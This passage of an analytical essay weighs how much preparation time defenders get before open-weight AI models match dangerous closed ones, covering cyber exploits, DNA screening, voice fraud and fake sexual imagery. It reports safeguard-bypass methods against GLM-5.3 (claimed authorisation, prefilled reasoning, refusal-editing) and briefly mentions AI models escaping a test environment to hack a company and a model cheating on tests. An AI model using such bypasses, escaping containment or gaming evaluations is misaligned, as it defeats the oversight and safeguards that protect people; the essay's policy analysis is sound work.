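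If a model can write convincing fraudulent emails to thousands of chosen targets, preparation might mean releasing a free tool that reliably detects them. If a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, preparation might mean forcing every company that makes DNA to order to screen its orders, or shutting down those that refuse. Marks thinks most of this work is worth doing anyway, since a dangerous model could become available in some other way.

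Marks thought that Llama 2 enabled no significant new harm, so under the rule Meta could have released it immediately. At the other extreme, nobody could ever release a model that explained how to turn rocks and air into a black hole. The rule is attractive because each side of the debate expects it to produce roughly the policy that side already wants. People who think dangerous capabilities will arrive slowly expect "evaluate, then open-source", while people who think they will arrive soon, with no defence available, expect something close to a ban. Marks thought the second outcome was a reasonable guess.

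Readers of the essay raised several objections besides the weak incentives for everyone else to finish the work. One said there are so many possible harms, especially once users combine a model with other tools, that nobody could show a model had none. Another objection was that small developers could not afford the testing. Someone replied that the rule could apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing, which would exempt most small developers.

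Another reader worried that pressure to release models will lead somebody to draw up a plan for strengthening society, set a date, and argue for release on that date whether or not the work is done. The same reader asked what would happen if the only adequate defence against AI-designed pathogens turned out to be monitoring the entire internet, which might be worse than not releasing the model.

Marks's most important assumption was that the best open model would always be two years behind the best closed one, which defenders would meanwhile be using throughout the economy. Commenters doubted that the lead would last, because closed developers might pause for safety reasons while open ones carried on, or each improvement at the frontier might become so expensive that others caught up. In cybersecurity, the lead has turned out to be much shorter than two years.

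### The head start that Mythos Preview gave

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic instead gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up, and wanted defenders to find and repair as many vulnerabilities as possible before that happened. The participants found more than 10,000 in important software.

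This was close to Marks's plan, except that defenders used one company's model to prepare for another company's. Anthropic had no control over when the second model would arrive.

In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, and only in controlled environments. Z.ai argued that a world with open attack surfaces also needs open defences. It opened a website listing more than 2,400 flaws that its models had found, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and offered to scan the code of open-source projects.

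Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented the launch as a challenge to restricted access, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools. That is a fair complaint about Glasswing, because volunteers maintained Log4j, and a head start for a chosen group does little for volunteer maintainers who aren't in it.

Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, but the model also became better at building exploits, which the company had not aimed for. In Z.ai's own tests, its score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open-weight models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

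Z.ai waited two weeks and then published the weights. Marks's proposal rules out this kind of deadline, and the sceptical reader had predicted it. Counting from 7 April, defenders with access to Mythos Preview had a head start of just under five months, about a tenth of which came from Z.ai's delay.

### What the September tests found

On 17 September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that CAISI put the model about four months behind the American frontier. Anthropic published its own tests twelve days later.

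| Anthropic's test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Full hijack of a program, on 100 tasks from open-source projects | 4% | 6% |

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both scored zero on the second test, which Anthropic takes as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. In the first test, each model made 410 attempts, so a gap of six successes could easily be chance. On this task, then, the downloadable model was about as good as the one Anthropic had thought too dangerous to sell.

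Anthropic also had a researcher use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in a popular browser. The model worked for a day, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker.

The safeguards were weak. Telling the model that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise worked 64 per cent of the time, and writing the start of its reasoning worked 92 per cent of the time. A version with its refusals edited out complied every time. None of these techniques worked on Anthropic's safeguarded models, though nobody outside the company can try the editing on them. The editing cost about $4,400 in computing at the first attempt, according to Blanco, or about $1,200, according to Vonk. Others posted edited versions within days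 of the model's release. These particular tests did not run any code, so they measured the model's willingness to help, not whether the attacks would have worked.

Fasano and colleagues conclude that the lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, and add that the same capabilities can help defenders. Anthropic sells a competing product and had staked its reputation on the danger of Mythos Preview, so outside results are useful. The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks, each with several stages that depended on one another. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

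Irregular also found a reason to discount some scores. In a separate test, it planted flaws in open-source code and measured whether the model could find them. Code memorised from training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs the researchers examined. A model can detect a planted flaw by comparing the code with a memorised original, but this does not help it find flaws that were there from the beginning. Irregular had seen memorisation help closed models too, so the problem affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between open and closed models.

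### Two months with the weights in public

On 6 October Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and often defends open models, argued that the disaster critics of open weights had in effect predicted had not happened. More than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, there was little public evidence that much had changed, and no serious attack had been publicly attributed to the model. He also suggested that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. He thought there would have been more break-ins, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden change.

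Later that month, people began talking about "Black October" after a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures, including flaws in GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the earlier argument but admits being nervous about it. Lambert concedes that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software, and gives more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability rather than a collapse. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that incident responders were overstretched, but sees this as the system working.

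The known incidents do not settle the question. In the week Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but GLM-5.3's weights were not yet public. At the end of October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions. Lambert points out that the crypto industry has a very long history of hacks, so it is a poor guide to whether new vulnerabilities are doing new harm to society. The July break-in at Hugging Face is one of the clearest cases of AI systems hacking a real company, but OpenAI's own models carried it out after escaping from a test environment.

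Lambert argues that public evidence implicates closed models in most known AI-assisted attacks. That is true, but the use of closed models is also more likely to be recorded. The developer of a hosted model can see its customers' requests, and several developers publish reports on the criminals they catch. When someone runs GLM-5.3 on a private machine, no company has a record of it, and the victim usually sees only the exploit. Downloaded models could therefore be responsible for many attacks without appearing in any report. But if hospitals or power stations had been failing on a new scale, people would have noticed even without knowing which model was responsible. So the first two months are decent evidence against immediate catastrophe but weak evidence about smaller harms.

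Finding a flaw is also only one step in an attack. Lambert gives the example of a Firefox exploit that Epoch AI, a research group, built with GLM-5.3. A criminal using it would still have to get people to visit the right website, then find a way to profit from the files. Each step gives defenders another chance to intervene, and most of these chances have nothing to do with the model.

### Exploits made from the repairs

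Epoch AI's experiment exposes a weakness in downstream defence. Because Firefox is open source, anyone can read its security fixes when the developers publish them, which may be some time before users receive them in an update, an interval called the patch gap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 a particular version of Firefox and the code changes made since. The model identified the security fixes and the flaws they repaired, then built attacks on the version people were still using. Loading a web page was enough to expose a visitor's files, including saved passwords and the cookies that keep people logged in. The computing cost about $1,000.

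According to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian report on the experiment, the attack worked on all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October and took the model 12 to 48 hours each time. A head start doesn't prevent this kind of attack. Glasswing's participants could remove flaws that existed in April, but developers publish new fixes every week, and a capable model can use each fix to find the flaw it repairs. Open source is at a disadvantage here because attackers can read the fixes too.

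A defence also worked in the same experiment. Every attack relied on another, previously unpublished flaw to escape from the sandbox, the sealed-off process in which a browser runs web pages. Epoch AI told Mozilla, which fixed the flaw in Firefox 159, released on 27 October. The researchers then spent about $100,000 trying to attack Chrome in the same way and failed, though a better model might succeed. They advise developers to shorten the patch gap and to avoid publishing fixes at the same time for several flaws that an attacker could chain together. Both measures change how developers release software, and they would help against every model.

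### How much repair the lead allows

The UK's AI Security Institute describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, with older closed models. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and got as far on long simulated attacks as a model released nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

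Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's estimate that the newer GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind. CAISI's estimate is about four months. The estimates differ because the size of the gap depends on the task. GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview at building browser exploits, but Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 was well ahead of both, scoring 78 per cent on ExploitBench to GLM-5.3's 54. AISI warns that its own figures do not predict how soon open models will match a sudden jump like Mythos Preview's. It adds that the figures may slightly overstate the gap, because it did not try very hard to get the best out of the open models.

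Whether four months is a long time depends on how quickly people fix flaws. Suppose defenders get a powerful new model on day one and need 90 days to find a flaw and write a patch. They then update half of the remaining machines every 43 days, the rate assumed earlier. The table shows the share of machines still exposed when an equally capable open model arrives, both in this case and if finding the flaw and writing the patch takes only 30 days.

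| Lead over open models | Still exposed, 90 days to a patch | Still exposed, 30 days to a patch |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 62% | 23% |
| 5 months | 38% | 14% |
| 7 months | 14% | 5% |
| 10 months | 3% | 1% |

On these assumptions, the narrowing that AISI measured, from ten months of lead to four, leaves about 18 times as many machines exposed with the slower patch. Defenders can make up for a shorter lead by working faster, since writing the patch two months sooner has exactly the same effect as two more months of lead. AI helps defenders write patches faster, but it does much less for a hospital that can't switch off a scanner to update it.

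The calculation leaves out machines whose owners never install anything and flaws that defenders find late in the period or not at all. It also applies the lead to everyone, although most organisations had no access to Mythos Preview and their useful head start began when a patch reached them. Even so, half a year is enough to do most of the repair work on well-maintained software, whereas many other harms can't be mostly repaired in that time.

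### Biology

No one can send out a patch against a biological virus the way a software company can for a bug, so the closest equivalent to blocking an exploit is to stop an attacker from getting the materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is, so a person with perfect instructions from a model may still be unable to obtain the virus. This screening costs little compared with the harm it prevents. Like a software patch, it is useful because the people who apply it, in this case the suppliers, don't want to help the attacker.

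However, screening works only if nearly every supplier takes part. Marks imagined a model that could tell an amateur which DNA companies and laboratories don't screen. Even if 95 per cent of suppliers screened, an attacker with that information could order from one of the others, whereas a software patch protects each computer owner who installs it from that flaw. In principle, governments could require screening within the months that a lead provides, but they would all have to do it. Screening also doesn't stop someone who already has the organism or can make the DNA without a supplier.

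If prevention fails, the remaining defences are medical. Vaccines take a year or more even when everything goes well, which is longer than any estimate of the open-weight lag, and for some viruses scientists may never develop one. Warning people is also harder. Marks notes that computer security encourages researchers to find and disclose weaknesses, while biosecurity discourages discussing them openly, partly because they are so hard to patch. For biological risks, the proposal's "disclose" step would have to be private, which makes it harder for outsiders to check that anybody has acted on it.

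Astral Codex Ten is less worried, though not because of any particular defence. Most people who attempt biological attacks are bad at it, and the median attack by a group or individual on Wikipedia's list killed no one. The blog argues that AI will make an attacker twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times more effective, and that a first small attack will frighten governments into acting. It applies the same reasoning to hacking. It also gives the main counterargument, that attacks are so rare and AI improves so fast that a large attack might come before any small one.

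A further problem with open weights is that a government that acts after the first attack can require screening or ban new releases, but the model that helped the attacker will already be on other people's computers. Waiting for a warning makes sense when the developer can withdraw the model afterwards, as with a hosted model. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) observe that leading developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern, and make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack might happen.

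### Fraud and sexual imagery

Some harms exploit people's habits, which no company can fix with a software update. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a case in which criminals used an artificial voice to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The "vulnerability" was that people recognise one another by voice, a habit so useful and ingrained that nobody would want to remove it altogether. Some researchers had proposed warning society that text or audio might be fake. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that constant suspicion is itself a burden and may lead people to distrust true information as well.

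Automatic detection seems more promising because a model that produces fakes can help recognise them, but an attacker with a copy of the detector can discard the fakes it catches. When Grover's makers filtered the disinformation model's articles this way, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them too. Even a good detector may be impractical. To catch fake voices on the telephone, somebody would have to monitor ordinary calls, pay for the computing, and accept that some real callers would be flagged as machines.

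Procedures can work better than detection where someone has the authority to enforce them. A company can require its staff to call back on a known number before sending money. This rule works however good the fake voice is, and it might take a week to introduce. Nobody can impose it on millions of families, so it will protect companies long before it protects the grandparents whom fraudsters also call.

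Fake sexual images are even harder to defend against. People can't protect themselves beforehand by installing software or changing their habits, short of staying out of photographs. The prospect of punishment in court may deter some people from making the images, and websites can limit their spread by removing them. But removal and punishment normally come after classmates or colleagues have seen the picture, when much of the harm to the victim has already been done.

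The estimates below are rough, and assume that defenders try.

| Harm | Main defence outside the model | How soon it can work | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins to well-maintained software | Patches | Days to months | Undiscovered flaws and the patch gap |
| Break-ins to neglected software | Patches or replacement | Years | Machines nobody looks after |
| Engineered pathogens | Screening of DNA orders | Months, with the necessary laws | Suppliers who don't screen |
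| Engineered pathogens, once released | Vaccines and treatments | A year or more | Early victims, and diseases without a vaccine |
| Voice fraud | Checking through a second channel | Weeks in a company, years in a population | People who trust the voice |
| Fake sexual images | Removal and punishment | After someone reports the image | Harm already done, and private copies |

One of Marks's readers expected many harms to be easier to cause than to prevent, such as the harm from a chatbot that people fall in love with. The reader allowed that some might be easier to prevent, since by the time an AI system can reliably break into software, it may also be able to rewrite that software with a mathematical proof that it is secure. This hope is most plausible for software, where attack and defence draw on the same skill. In other areas, the skill that causes harm is less useful for defence. A model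 that can design a virus may help with a vaccine, but people still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and persuade others to take it, and a model that makes fake nudes does not help the person depicted.
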